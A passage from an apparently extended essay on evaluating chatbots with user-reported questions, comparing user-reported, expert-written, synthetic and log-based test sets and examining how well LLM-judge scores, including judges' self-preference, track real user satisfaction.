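Roy Chowdhury and Garimella decided against publicly releasing the conversations donated to them. Each donor's chat history covers up to several years and comes with the donor's age, gender and country, so the events in it could identify someone even without a name. Donors had also agreed to research use but not to publication. The researchers instead publish labels for each conversation, such as its topic and month, and let academics apply for access to part of the text. Applicants must agree not to re-identify anyone, pass the data on or use it commercially. The examples in the paper are paraphrases without exact ages, drug names or places.

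Their reasons apply less strongly to URS, because a few separate questions reveal less than a whole history and participants knew that the researchers might publish their questions. Withholding the text also makes an evaluation set less useful than it would make a usage study, since labels are enough to recalculate how many conversations were about health, but scoring a model requires the text itself.

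Researchers could keep the text private and test models on other people's behalf. This would also keep the questions out of public training data, reducing the overlap described in section 5. But many leading models run only on their developers' servers, so the researchers would have to send every question to those companies. Participants should know this before they agree.

Before releasing a test, researchers can measure how any privacy protection affects it. They can score several models on a sample of the original questions and on the cleaned versions, then publish how much the scores and rankings changed. They should run the models on their own computers unless participants have agreed to let outside companies see the originals. Lermen and colleagues suggest that, before publishing the data, researchers also study whether AI agents could identify anyone from it.

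Researchers could also show participants the cleaned question and ask them to approve it, correct it or withdraw it. Marta would notice a revealing detail that a stranger would miss, and she would be agreeing to a specific text instead of to publication in general. However, researchers would have to contact everyone a second time, and many won't reply. Those who withdraw will probably be the people with the most personal cases, so the finished set would contain even fewer sensitive requests, which were already likely to be missing (see section 4).

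## Comparison with expert-written, synthetic and log-based test sets

The argument for testing chatbots on conversations that users report has three premises: a test meant for users should predict how well a model serves them, questions from real use predict this better than invented ones, and reported cases come from real use. Wang and colleagues reason similarly when they object that hand-designed tasks, such as the 3,000 in TencentLLMEval, may differ from what people do with chatbots. Someone who accepts all three premises should prefer URS to such a set when choosing a chatbot.

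### A test for users should predict how well a model serves them

A model can serve people well in one sense and badly in another. For *GAUGE* (2026), 25 AI agents handled requests from simulated customers, and a panel of three people rated the conversations. Satisfaction was unrelated to whether the agent had completed the task. A polite agent that never issues a requested refund might still get a good rating. Evaluators therefore have to decide which outcome a test should predict before they can check whether it does.

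A benchmark may predict very little even when the outcome is clearly defined. On 12 June 2026, a US export control order cut off access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for 19 days. Most of its users switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 10.8 points lower on SWE-Bench Pro, a coding benchmark. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) compared 297 of these developers with 8,908 who had never used Fable 5. With Fable 5, the share of their proposed code changes that were merged within a week was only 1.4 percentage points higher (95% interval −1.4 to +4.3). Hua also studied six model upgrades that had raised SWE-Bench Pro scores by 5 to 18 points, and none significantly changed the share merged.

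Merging is a crude measure of success, however. Before the upgrades, developers already merged 94.5% of their changes within a week, so a better model could add at most 5.5 points. In a sample of 2,019 changes, authors had merged 95% themselves, usually without anyone else's approval. A merge therefore shows that the author wanted to keep the code, but not how good it was or how long it took to write. The number of changes merged per week had more room to grow. It rose by 2.4% after upgrades, but the interval runs from −4.9% to +10.2%, so a useful gain is still possible. Hua's results are a reason not to treat a benchmark gain as a gain in work done, but they don't count against the premise, which is about what a test for users should do.

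### Questions from real use predict this better

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK medical scenarios written by doctors and asked them to name relevant conditions and decide what to do. Some participants could consult one of three language models, while the control group mostly searched the web or relied on what they knew. When given the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than the control group.

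Exam questions did not predict these failures. The researchers picked 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a set based on medical licensing exams. The models' scores on them were largely uncorrelated with the results of the people using the models. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20%. Replacing the participants with simulated patients didn't help much either, because the simulated patients did better than the real people and their results correlated only weakly with the real ones.

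The same study also suggests how much real questions could add. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, so performance fell by about 26 points between the full scenario and the conversation, and by at least another 34 points between the conversation and the participant's final answer. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the opening message left out information the model needed. A test made of people's own opening messages would capture some of the first loss, which complete, tidy exam questions miss. No fixed set of questions can capture the second loss, because it happens after the model has replied.

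Arena-Hard, the heavily filtered set described in section 6, reproduced a website's ranking of models better than random samples of the same website's prompts did. A sceptic could argue from this that realism isn't what makes a question informative. But Arena-Hard's prompts also came from real users, so the result supports choosing carefully among real questions more than inventing them. To test whether realism matters, researchers need to give the same models real and invented questions and compare the rankings.

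### Rankings on real and invented questions

Few studies have done this, and none of those below used questions from a questionnaire.

The largest comparison of recent models is in EUDAIMONIA, the test of unhealthy attachment from section 5. Huang and colleagues scored 26 models on 322 opening messages from real ChatGPT users and on 647 messages that language models had rewritten from other real ones. The models' rates of bad behaviour on the two parts correlated at 0.92, and the same two models did best on both. When seven annotators saw a real message beside a rewritten one, they identified the real one only 29% of the time.

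Some models of similar quality still changed places. On the real messages, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 broke 32.1% of the rules tested and Claude Opus 5.5 broke 33.5%. On the rewritten ones, GPT-5.4 broke 35.6% and Claude Opus 5.5 broke 26.5%. Differences in topic may explain much of this. Small talk made up 47.8% of the real messages, while personal development made up 45.7% of the rewritten ones. Because rewriting keeps the subject and tone of a real message, the correlation of 0.92 is probably higher than it would be for questions that a model writes from scratch.

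van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx (2025), in *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?*, tested systems that look up documents before answering. They used four sets of human questions, including two sets of real queries that people had put to a software company's assistants, and had GPT-4o write synthetic questions about the same documents. To compare rankings, they used Kendall's tau:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

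A τ of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. Five models form ten pairs, so reversing the order of one pair lowers τ from 1 to 0.8.

When the systems differed only in how they retrieved documents, synthetic questions and real users' questions produced similar rankings, with an average τ of 0.84 on the measure of answer quality that agreed best. When the systems used different language models, τ was often low and sometimes negative. The synthetic questions were also easier and mostly more specific than the real users' questions, which could be general or vague. These results are the most direct evidence that synthetic questions can mislead someone choosing a model, but they come from about 100 questions per set and five models that are now old.

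Evidence from search engines is more favourable to synthetic questions. *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (Rahmani, Ramineni et al., 2025) compared search systems on 51 real queries and 31 written by language models. The two sets of queries ranked the systems with moderate to good agreement. However, systems tended to score higher on the synthetic queries, and those built on GPT-4 had an advantage on queries that GPT-4 had written. If the same bias affects chatbot tests, a company's models may do better on questions written by another of its models.

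Synthetic questions can also stand in for exam questions, at least for ranking models overall. *YourBench* (2025) generated new versions of parts of MMLU, a general knowledge test. Ranked by average score, seven models came out in the same order on both versions, but the rank correlation across individual subjects was only 0.30. The synthetic version could therefore have misled someone looking for the best model for one subject. MMLU also doesn't consist of users' requests, so this agreement can't show that either version predicts how well a model serves users.

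The widest disagreement is in *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which ranked ten models by the code suggestions that 1,642 developers accepted while doing their own work. The ranking had correlations between −0.15 and 0.10 with three fixed coding benchmarks, and 0.62 with visitors' coding votes on Chatbot Arena. The developers' tasks were more realistic than the benchmarks', but the scoring also differed. Developers chose between two suggestions within seconds, while the benchmarks mark finished answers, so it is impossible to tell how much of the disagreement comes from the tasks. With only ten models, a correlation of 0.10 is also compatible with a true value from about −0.6 to 0.7.

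Overall, the evidence is thin. Invented questions often preserve the order of systems that are far apart, but they are less reliable for close competitors, single subjects and models from different companies. The order of the two search systems in Section 1 also reversed depending on whether the question writers already knew the answers. Researchers can't tell from a change in ranking which ranking is right. They would also have to measure how well each model serves people.

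A smaller study could still show how much the source of the questions affects the ranking of models. Researchers could take 300 URS questions and have a specialist and a language model each write a new question with the same intent as each original. They could then use the same judge to score ten models on all 900 questions, which would keep the mix of intents and the scoring constant.

### Reported cases come from real use

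User-reported cases come from a skewed part of real use. People report what they remember and don't mind publishing, and URS contains few requests to edit text (see section 4). A planned test set can sometimes be closer to a particular group's needs than a skewed set of real cases. A law firm that wants help with contracts would learn more from 20 contracts that its own lawyers made up than from the New Year messages and news articles in URS.

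Skewed selection affects which needs appear in a set, but the questions in it are still real. They have the missing details and odd phrasing that an author would have to think of including. This is a reasonable reply when the alternative is a general set of invented questions, although it wouldn't help the law firm.

Platform logs are just as real as the use cases reported in questionnaires, and users didn't pick them out for publication. Wang and colleagues argue that logs from a single service have their own bias, because some people can't use that service and others use it only for the tasks it suits. AlignBench's 683 Chinese questions, for example, all come from the logs of the chatbot ChatGLM. But the questionnaire reduced this bias only a little, because 82% of the URS cases came from ChatGPT.

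Public logs can also come from a skewed selection of users. The people in WildChat, the source of WildBench and EUDAIMONIA, agreed to let researchers collect their conversations in exchange for free access to ChatGPT, so someone with a confidential letter to edit had good reason to use another service. The three premises therefore give some support for preferring reported questions to invented ones in a test for users, but they don't establish that reported questions are better than logged ones.

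### Expert-written sets at their best

Section 1's description of expert-written items as questions that nobody needed answered is too harsh for the best of them. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025) presents 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, each based on something a professional had produced at work. The professionals had an average of 14 years' experience. Each task includes a request, often with reference files, and the finished piece of work. Reviewers checked each task at least three times and sent comments back for revision.

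These tasks are much harder than a typical reported question. They would take a professional seven hours on average, and some would take weeks. The professional's own work is a reliable standard for comparison. Graders from the same occupation rank the human's and the model's unlabeled work. Their judgments still depend partly on taste, as human graders agreed with each other 71% of the time, and an automated grader agreed with them 66% of the time.

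To grade one model on the 220 public tasks, OpenAI collected three answers to each task and had three people grade every answer, for a total of 1,980 comparisons. Each comparison took over an hour, so the grading amounts to more than a year of full-time work for one person. An LLM judge can score a model on all of the URS questions without taking any expert's time.

GDPval also gives the model a precise and complete request, though finding out what is needed is often part of the job. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge this, and found that models did worse with less context. They excluded tasks that need personal information, company software or conversations with other people. A good GDPval score is therefore strong evidence that a model can do well-specified work, but weaker evidence about how it handles a hurried request from someone who hasn't explained the problem.

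Specialists can also ask questions that a general survey would probably never collect. For *ExpertQA* (Malaviya, Lee and colleagues, 2023), 524 people with training and at least three years' experience in their field wrote five questions each, and the researchers kept 2,177 from 32 fields. One asks which singing exercises would suit a teenager with puberphonia, an unusually high voice that persists after puberty. The experts then checked models' answers to their own questions, claim by claim, and corrected them, which produced reference answers that an ordinary URS participant could not have supplied.

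Malaviya and colleagues asked experts for questions they had met at work or were curious about, so some reflect real needs. They describe the questions as a simulation of experts looking for information, because they had no access to real query logs. Of the 2,177 questions, 853 are about hypothetical situations, partly because the instructions required every expert to write at least two questions about a described scenario.

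### Synthetic sets at their best

Language models can quickly and cheaply write scenarios to fill a known gap in a test set. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests emotional support, a need that people may be reluctant to report in a questionnaire. The researchers had language models write 30 scenarios for each of seven areas, including grief, loneliness and trauma. A model then rated every scenario on several quality criteria, and the researchers kept only those that scored at least 3 on all of them. The final set had 210 scenarios, spread evenly over the seven areas.

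In the test, GPT-5.5 played the person seeking support and exchanged three rounds of messages with each of 49 models. The full run produced about 17,800 judged conversations and cost about $541 in model fees, or 3 cents per conversation. Between OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, the score for knowing when not to give advice fell by 2.44 points on a ten-point scale, while the average over all nine qualities fell by only 0.32. A general test could easily miss that change.

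One weakness is that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the scenarios for four areas and GPT-5.4 wrote those for the other three. If the tested models handle grief better than loneliness, the cause could be the subject or the model that wrote the scenarios. Having both models write scenarios for every area would separate these effects with little extra work.

Simulated users are a bigger problem. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The simulated users were more cooperative, gave more information at the start and objected less often when something went wrong. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that changing the model that played the user could change an agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points. Simulations underestimated agents' performance on hard tasks and overestimated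 it on moderately difficult ones. They were least accurate for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English. Researchers can use simulated users for experiments they need to repeat often, but they should check important results with real people.

### Logs at their best

With enough logs, researchers can find behaviour that a questionnaire would probably miss. EUDAIMONIA, for example, found its 322 real messages among WildChat's 1.4 million English prompts. At that rate, a set of 1,846 cases would contain fewer than one such message on average. Running the best model on every prompt would have cost too much, so a small, cheap model filtered the prompts first and stronger models checked those that remained.

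Logs also preserve whole conversations. Huang and colleagues found 229 conversations in which ChatGPT's first reply was harmless but a later one broke a rule. A set that keeps only the first question, as URS does, can't include such failures.

Searching by ChatGPT's replies favours messages that cause trouble for ChatGPT in particular. To reduce this bias, the researchers collected replies to the same messages from three other models and added any rules that those models broke. Such a set is good for testing a known danger, but the proportion of bad replies in it doesn't measure how often users get them, because the researchers selected messages that tend to produce bad replies.

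### The four sources compared

Wang and colleagues list MT-Bench-101, a larger synthetic set with 1,388 cases, among the alternatives to URS. The table compares the four sources when each is done well.

| | User-reported | Expert-written | Synthetic | Platform log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named sets | URS (1,846 cases) | GDPval (1,320 tasks), ExpertQA (2,177 questions) | MT-Bench-101 (1,388 cases), emotional support scenarios (210) | WildBench (1,024 tasks), AlignBench (683 questions), EUDAIMONIA's real messages (322) |
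| Realism | Real needs, usually in the user's words, but users choose them | Sometimes real work, with unusually clear instructions | Plausible needs, in wording that may be too specific or helpful | Real needs and whole conversations, usually from one service |
| Difficulty | Mixed, with many easy questions | Can be very high | Adjustable, but often easier than real questions | Mixed, with enough material to select hard questions |
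| Answers that can be checked | Few | Many, because specialists can supply or correct them | Many if questions come from a document, though the model may make mistakes | Few |
| Rare needs | Only by luck | Those a specialist thinks of | Any that the researchers plan for | Those that a large search can find |
| Cost | Low (at most 58p per URS case in payments) | High, often hours of skilled work per item | Very low | Low for the operator; filtering costs extra |
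| Privacy | Moderate risk; users can agree to publication | Low risk after removing clues to the author and employer | Lowest risk | High risk, especially with whole conversations |
| Ease of renewal | Needs a new survey | Slow | Fast | Fast for the operator; others wait for a release |
| Leakage into training data | Chatbot companies already have most questions | Low while the tasks stay private | Low for new private items | High for public logs; operators may also train on their own |

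Publishing any of these sets makes leakage more likely. GDPval limits it by releasing only 220 of its 1,320 tasks. EUDAIMONIA published its opening messages in May 2026 but kept its 229 longer conversations private. Rankings of 15 models on the two parts correlated at 0.73. The same two models, both released after May, ranked highest on both parts, so their good scores on the public messages were probably not due to memory alone.

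### Mixed designs

Researchers can also ask users what they need and then write the test questions themselves. For *UCFE*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) surveyed 804 people about financial tasks. Most respondents (82%) considered multi-turn tasks important, so the researchers made these the core of their benchmark. They wrote 330 questions of 17 types, using material such as analysts' reports, securities law and accounting exams. GPT-4o simulated the user, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared the models' answers. The scores for 11 models had a correlation of 0.78 with human preferences.

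None of the 330 questions came from a participant, and the mix of users they are meant for doesn't match the survey respondents. Students made up 47% of respondents and financial professionals only 10%, yet 150 of the questions (45%) are meant for analysts. This emphasis may be sensible, because analysts' tasks are harder and mistakes in them can cost more. The survey of 804 people is evidence that users want help with finance over several messages, but it doesn't show that they ask these questions.

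Yoran, Amouyal and colleagues (2024), in *AssistantBench*, stayed closer to users' own requests. They asked 18 people they knew for web searches that had recently taken them at least several minutes. Participants found it hard to think of varied examples, and supplied 72 tasks in total. Crowdworkers then used these as templates for new tasks. They could, for example, change the actor in a request for the best-rated Daniel Craig film under 150 minutes on Netflix. The researchers also recruited 35 specialists on Prolific to add professional needs.

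The final set has 214 tasks. Of these, 112 came from the participants and specialists, and the other 102 are variations written by crowdworkers, which may not reflect anyone's actual needs. Every task has a short answer that a program can check, such as a name, a number or a list of prices. The researchers edited some tasks to make this possible, for example by adding a date so that the answer wouldn't change.

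AssistantBench thus combines real needs with reliable scoring, which URS lacks, but only for needs that have a definite answer, which excludes requests for career advice or a birthday message. None of the 2024 models scored above 26%, and the specialists' tasks were the hardest. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) tested 12 models, up to GPT-5, on a subset of 33 tasks. AssistantBench's development set also has 33 tasks, none of them from the specialists. If the subset is the development set, the leaderboard's scores leave out the hardest part of the benchmark.

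The work can also be divided the other way, with specialists choosing the situations and a model writing them up. For *HEART-Bench* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), experts outlined 64 situations, eight for each of eight stages of life. Claude Opus 4.6 expanded the outlines, and two psychology researchers reviewed the results. The benchmark has 673 multiple-choice questions about what a fictional character would do. When three other experts answered 176 of them without seeing the answer key, all three chose the expected answer for 89.2% of them. Synthetic text can therefore have reliable answers, though getting them took a lot of expert review.

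Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, build a single test set from lightly edited real questions, expert-written questions for situations that users rarely raise, and synthetic questions that fill the remaining gaps. They keep about 65% of the set from one round to the next to track changes over time, and replace the rest as the subject develops. They don't publish the questions, so companies can't train on them, but outsiders can't check them either. Anyone using this design should report scores for each source separately, since a single average would hide a model that does well on experts' questions and badly on users'.

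### Which source suits which purpose

The best starting point for choosing a product is a set of real requests similar to the buyer's own. A company with enough chatbot logs can use those, if its staff agree. Individuals and small organisations can use the URS scores for the intents and languages they care about. If mistakes would be serious, a few questions with specialist-checked answers are worth adding. The buyer should then have some of the intended users try the leading candidates, because the medical study by Bean and colleagues suggests that a model can give good answers and still fail to help.

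Expert-written tasks, preferably ones that remain private, are better for tracking the most advanced abilities. Many reported questions, such as converting gallons to litres, are too easy to show much difference between new and old models. In 2024, GPT-4o already averaged 8.15 on URS, above the 8 points assigned to the reference answers. GDPval leaves more room for scores to rise because once most models beat the professional's work, evaluators can compare them with a stronger model instead. In 2025, the best model's work was at least as good as the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons.

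Reported cases are least useful for testing rare dangers. If a set of 1,846 independent cases contained no example of a given dangerous request, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 600 (3 ÷ 1,846, the usual 95% limit when a sample contains none). The limit for URS would be higher, because participants chose what to report and reviewers removed harmful content. It is better to search logs for dangers that have already occurred, then have a model write variations to get enough cases to compare models. Dangers that nobody has yet encountered won't be in any log, so specialists have to imagine them first.

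## Whether scores on such a set match user satisfaction

A benchmark built from real questions is useful only if its scores rise when users would be more satisfied. In URS, GPT-4 rather than users scores the tested answers, so the benchmark's usefulness depends on how well GPT-4's scores match what people think of those answers.

### How the judge scored one answer

Wang and colleagues gave the judge five criteria for each intent. For factual questions, these were factuality, user satisfaction, clarity, completeness and logical coherence. For creative requests, richness and creativity replaced clarity and completeness. "User satisfaction" here means the judge's own estimate of whether the answer meets the user's needs.

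The instructions tie the final score to a reference answer worth 8 points. An irrelevant, false or harmful answer gets 1 or 2. One that basically meets the user's needs but is weak on some criteria gets 5 or 6, and one about as good as the reference gets 7 or 8. Only an answer significantly better than the reference can get 9 or 10.

One example in Wang and colleagues' paper is a question in Chinese about the recommended daily intake of supplements. The reference answer gives doses for eight nutrients, including iron, zinc and omega-3, and advises the user to consult a doctor. The judge gave a score of 5 to Qwen-max's answer, which had doses for only three nutrients (vitamin C, calcium and vitamin D) but included an upper limit for vitamin C, which the reference lacks. Qwen-max also advised seeing a doctor and recommended a balanced diet first.

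The example doesn't include the judge's reasons, but Qwen-max probably lost points for its shorter list. A user who takes only vitamin C might have preferred its answer. The case is also labeled Seek Creativity, so the judge had to consider how creative and rich the answer was, although the user had asked for facts.

### The scores from 2024

Wang and colleagues scored ten chatbot services, and GPT-4o came first with 8.15. In the April version, an older GPT-4 came first with 8.16, and the judge compared its new answers with reference answers from the same model. If the references stayed the same, GPT-4o scored no higher than the model that wrote them.

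These scores are now mainly of historical interest. The project's GitHub page, *User-Centric Evaluation of LLMs*, is open to contributions, but in May 2026 it still listed only the ten models from April 2024.

### The correlation of 0.95 across six intents

Wang and colleagues report two correlations as evidence that URS scores match human preferences. For the first, they averaged the ten models' scores on each intent and compared each average with participants' general satisfaction with chatbots for that intent. The correlation was 0.95, but the calculation has only six data points, one for each intent.

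The Fisher transformation shows how uncertain a correlation r from n points is. It converts r to a scale on which the error is roughly normal:

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)), with a standard error of 1 / √(n − 3)

For r = 0.95 and n = 6, z is 1.83 with a standard error of 0.58. Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives 0.70 and 2.96, which convert back to a 95% interval for r of about 0.60 to 0.99. This interval is only a rough guide, because the formula assumes that the points are independent draws from a larger population, which is doubtful for six intents from a fixed list.

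The six points also seem to fall into two groups. In the April scores, the models averaged between 7.25 and 7.45 on factual questions, professional problems and text assistance, and between 6.47 and 6.90 on advice, creativity and leisure. Participants were likewise more satisfied with the first group. Much of the correlation could therefore come from one difference between the groups, which is that chatbots do better on tasks with clearer standards.

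More importantly, this correlation can't show that URS ranks models as users would. If someone swapped the scores of GPT-4 and DeepSeek-chat, the best and worst models in April, on every intent, GPT-4 would rank last and DeepSeek-chat first. But each intent's average would stay the same, and so would the correlation of 0.95. At most, the correlation shows that chatbots score higher on the kinds of request for which participants rated them higher. Those ratings probably describe ChatGPT more than the other services, since most of the participants' cases came from it.

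### The correlation of 0.94 across ten models

The second correlation does concern the ranking of models. It uses the five annotators' comparisons from section 6, in which each of the 400 questions came with answers from two randomly paired models. The annotators, who didn't know which models had written the answers, chose the better one or called them equal. From the 350 pairs that they could decide on, the researchers calculated Bradley–Terry scores, which assign each model a strength such that

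P(A beats B) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

where a and b are the strengths of models A and B. A model that is one unit stronger than another should win about 73% of their comparisons. These strengths had a correlation of 0.94 with the URS scores. With ten models, the Fisher interval runs from about 0.76 to 0.99, so the agreement is probably strong even at the low end.

This is good evidence that URS can separate strong models from weak ones, but much weaker evidence about models with similar scores. Ten models form 45 pairs, so the 350 usable judgements average about eight per pair. Swapping the URS scores of Claude 3 Opus and Qwen-max, which differ by 0.02, would hardly change the correlation. The overall correlation also does not show whether the ranking is right for any one intent.

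The 50 undecided pairs may not be a random sample either. The annotators lacked the knowledge to judge them, presumably most often on professional problems. If so, the human check is least complete for that intent, which is the largest in the scored set.

A correlation across models can also hide many errors on single answers, because random errors largely cancel out when researchers average hundreds of scores. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviews 13 studies that compared judges' scores with experts'. The correlations ranged from 0.40 to 0.94, with a median of 0.69. The review also warns that correlation and agreement measure different things. If a judge scores every answer two points higher than an expert does, its scores correlate perfectly with the expert's but never match them.

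Even a moderate correlation can be almost uninformative when it is based on only a few models. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026) found a rank correlation of 0.60 between a judge and human raters across five models. The same approximate calculation gives an interval from −0.60 to 0.97, so the true correlation could be strongly positive, near zero or negative.

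### Asking the people who needed the answers

The annotators were also judging answers to other people's questions. They might prefer a thorough list of supplements without knowing that the person who asked wanted only one dose.

URS already contains data for a more direct test. Participants rated their satisfaction with each chatbot answer they reported (section 2), but neither correlation uses those ratings. Researchers could have the judge score the original answers and compare its scores with the users' ratings. If all 1,846 cases had a usable answer and rating, a correlation of 0.5 would have an interval of only about 0.47 to 0.53, or slightly wider because one person's cases tend to resemble each other. The ratings may reflect later parts of the conversation, so conversations with a single exchange would give the cleanest comparison.

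That would test the judge on the original chatbots' answers, most of which came from ChatGPT. To test a ranking of newer models, researchers could return to willing participants and show them two models' answers to their own question without naming the models. The participants would still remember what they had needed if the researchers asked soon enough.

*Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) suggests that scores from LLM judges may not match user satisfaction well. In the study, people said which parts of personalised research reports, and of the system's profiles of them, they liked or disliked. Four LLM judges, given the same background and six examples, then tried to predict these reactions. For every disliked output, the test included two that the same user had liked, so always predicting "liked" would be right two-thirds of the time. None of the judges did better than that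 kind of guess. Reactions to these reports depended heavily on individual taste, so judges might do better on ordinary factual questions.

### One model as both reference and judge

GPT-4 wrote the URS reference answers and then judged other models against them, which could favour GPT-4. It may score answers in its own style higher, and using its own answers as references makes that style the standard. It may also make the same mistakes as its references, and so mark down a correct answer for disagreeing with a wrong one.

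Wang and colleagues checked the ranking of GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on 200 cases, varying which model wrote the references and which judged. GPT-4 scored higher with its own references, whichever model judged, but the two scored about the same with Claude's references. GPT-4 also scored higher when Qwen both wrote the references and judged, which is the most reassuring result because Qwen has no obvious bias towards either model. GPT-4 was probably the better model on these cases, but the size of its lead depended on which model wrote the references.

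In a further check, Qwen and GLM each strongly favoured their own answers when they both wrote the reference answers and acted as judge. Wang and colleagues argue that GPT-4 was a more accurate judge, based on a measure they call rating bias. They asked a judge to score a second answer from the same model that had written the reference. If that model is consistent, the second answer should also get 8, and GPT-4's scores were closer to 8 than Qwen's or GLM's. But this measures how consistently a judge uses the scale, and a judge could give 8 to every repeat answer while still underrating every answer written in a different style.

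Wang and colleagues also compared the chatbots with Google Search on 57 factual questions. GPT-4 averaged 8.63 and GPT-3.5 averaged 6.95. Summaries that GPT-4 wrote using only Google's top five results averaged 6.47, and the top page by itself averaged 5.14. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign of how useful chatbots are for factual questions, since web pages often don't answer directly. That is plausible, but the judge had no independent source of facts, so a correct web page could have lost points where GPT-4's reference was wrong.

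Newer judges haven't solved this problem. In UXBench, the test of user experience from section 6, Hong and colleagues had several judges decide whether models' answers were good. The table shows the share of answers each judge approved. The trained judge is a model they trained on users' reactions.

| Model that wrote the answers | GPT-5.2 as judge | Gemini 3.1 Pro as judge | Trained judge |
|---|---|---|---|
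| GPT-5.2 | 78.3% | 84.5% | 30.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 68.8% | 90.8% | 41.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 44.3% | 82.3% | 44.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41.5% | 95.9% | 57.1% |

The results were even starker in direct comparisons on 500 cases. GPT-5.2 preferred GPT-5.1's answer to Gemini 3.1 Pro's 80.6% of the time, and Gemini 3.1 Pro preferred its own 83.8% of the time, but Claude Opus 4.7 preferred both rivals' answers to its own. Because favouritism is common but not universal, an evaluator can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount from the scores a judge gives its own company's models.

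### Predicting likes and dislikes

Hong and colleagues released UXBench in June 2026 to test judges against the reactions of the people who received the answers. Its 7,400 cases come from users who had joined a programme that let the researchers use their logs. The labels are based mainly on likes and dislikes, but people rarely press either button, so the researchers also looked for signs of dissatisfaction such as repeated questions.

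The benchmark has three parts. In the first, a judge sees a conversation and predicts whether the user was satisfied with the last answer. Half of its 2,000 cases have positive feedback and half negative, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Judge | Overall accuracy | Liked answers recognised | Disliked answers caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75.3% | 89.1% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 75.0% | 85.0% | 65.1% |
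| DeepSeek V3 | 55.6% | 99.7% | 11.6% |
| Trained judge | 77.2% | 82.1% | 72.4% |

Claude Opus 4.7 had the best overall accuracy of the 26 untrained models, yet it approved of more than a third of the answers that users disliked. All 26 leaned towards approval. Users complained most often about verbosity (34.3% of the disliked answers) and much less often about factual errors (11.0%). Hong and colleagues suspect that models detect factual errors better than they detect tedious or insensitive answers.

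When Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 scored answers on several criteria, as URS does, they detected 20.0% to 42.4% of the answers that users disliked, compared with 42.6% to 59.4% when they used a single rating scale. Having the judge first infer what kind of person the user was raised accuracy by an average of 4.54 percentage points across five models.

Hong and colleagues trained the judge on about 17,000 answers that users had liked or disliked in May 2026. The test cases dated from January to March, so the judge had not seen them in training. Its overall accuracy was only 1.9 percentage points higher than Claude Opus 4.7's, but the share of disliked answers it identified was 10.9 points higher.

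Perfect accuracy may be impossible because two people can react differently to the same answer. Three people with experience in customer service judged samples of 50 cases and were right 66%, 68% and 74% of the time. They identified 72% to 76% of the disliked answers, so at least two of them were harsher than the users, whereas the models were too lenient. Samples of 50 cases are too small to show that the trained judge is better than a person.

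The second part has 4,900 requests whose original answers users had disliked. Models answer them again, and the trained judge labels each new answer as satisfactory or not. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 57.1% of its answers labeled satisfactory. Newer models tended to do better, but the correlation with release date was only 0.52, with an interval from 0.02 to 0.85. The last part tests replies to 500 explicit complaints, and even the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had only 12.8% of its replies labeled satisfactory.

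These rankings depend on the trained judge, and the follow-up, UXBench Pro, gives some reason to doubt that judge's accuracy. Hong and colleagues tested judges on 800 pairs of answers, inferring each user's preference from logged behaviour. A judge trained on separate likes and dislikes, much like the one in UXBench, picked the preferred answer 52.75% of the time, which is no better than chance. General-purpose models picked it 55% to 65% of the time, and human annotators averaged 82.7%.

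A judge trained on pairs of answers did much better, at 76.9%. Its training pairs came from cases where users had asked the assistant to try again and were assumed to prefer the second answer. Some test pairs came from the same kind of behaviour, which may have raised its score. Still, the gap suggests that researchers who want to rank models should train judges on comparisons, and that a judge can predict likes fairly well but be unable to predict which of two answers a user would choose.

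### What the errors do to a score

Suppose Claude Opus 4.7's rates on UXBench held for every model under test. If users would like a share s of a model's answers, the judge would approve

0.891s + 0.385(1 − s) = 0.385 + 0.506s

A model that satisfies users 80% of the time would score 79.0%, and one that satisfies them 60% of the time would score 68.9%. The scores rank the two models correctly, but the gap between them shrinks from 20 points to about 10. Researchers would need more questions to detect the smaller gap, and readers would underestimate how much the choice of model matters.

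The judge can also rank models in the wrong order if it misses one kind of fault more often than another. Suppose users would like 70% of model V's answers and 75% of model W's. The judge rejects 40% of V's bad answers, which are long-winded, and 80% of W's, which contain factual errors. If it approves 89.1% of the good answers from both models, it will approve 80.4% of V's answers overall and 71.8% of W's. V then scores almost nine points higher, although users would like fewer of its answers. Adding more questions of the same kind would only make the wrong ranking look more certain.

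This is a serious concern for URS. Its instructions to the judge state that longer answers aren't necessarily better, but the criteria for several intents include completeness or richness, and a long answer can score well on both. The UXBench figures don't apply directly to URS, since they come from one Chinese assistant and the URS judge also had a reference answer. But anyone using a judge should have people rate a sample of each model's answers and publish how often the judge missed a bad answer from each model. A single accuracy figure for all models would hide the difference between V and W.

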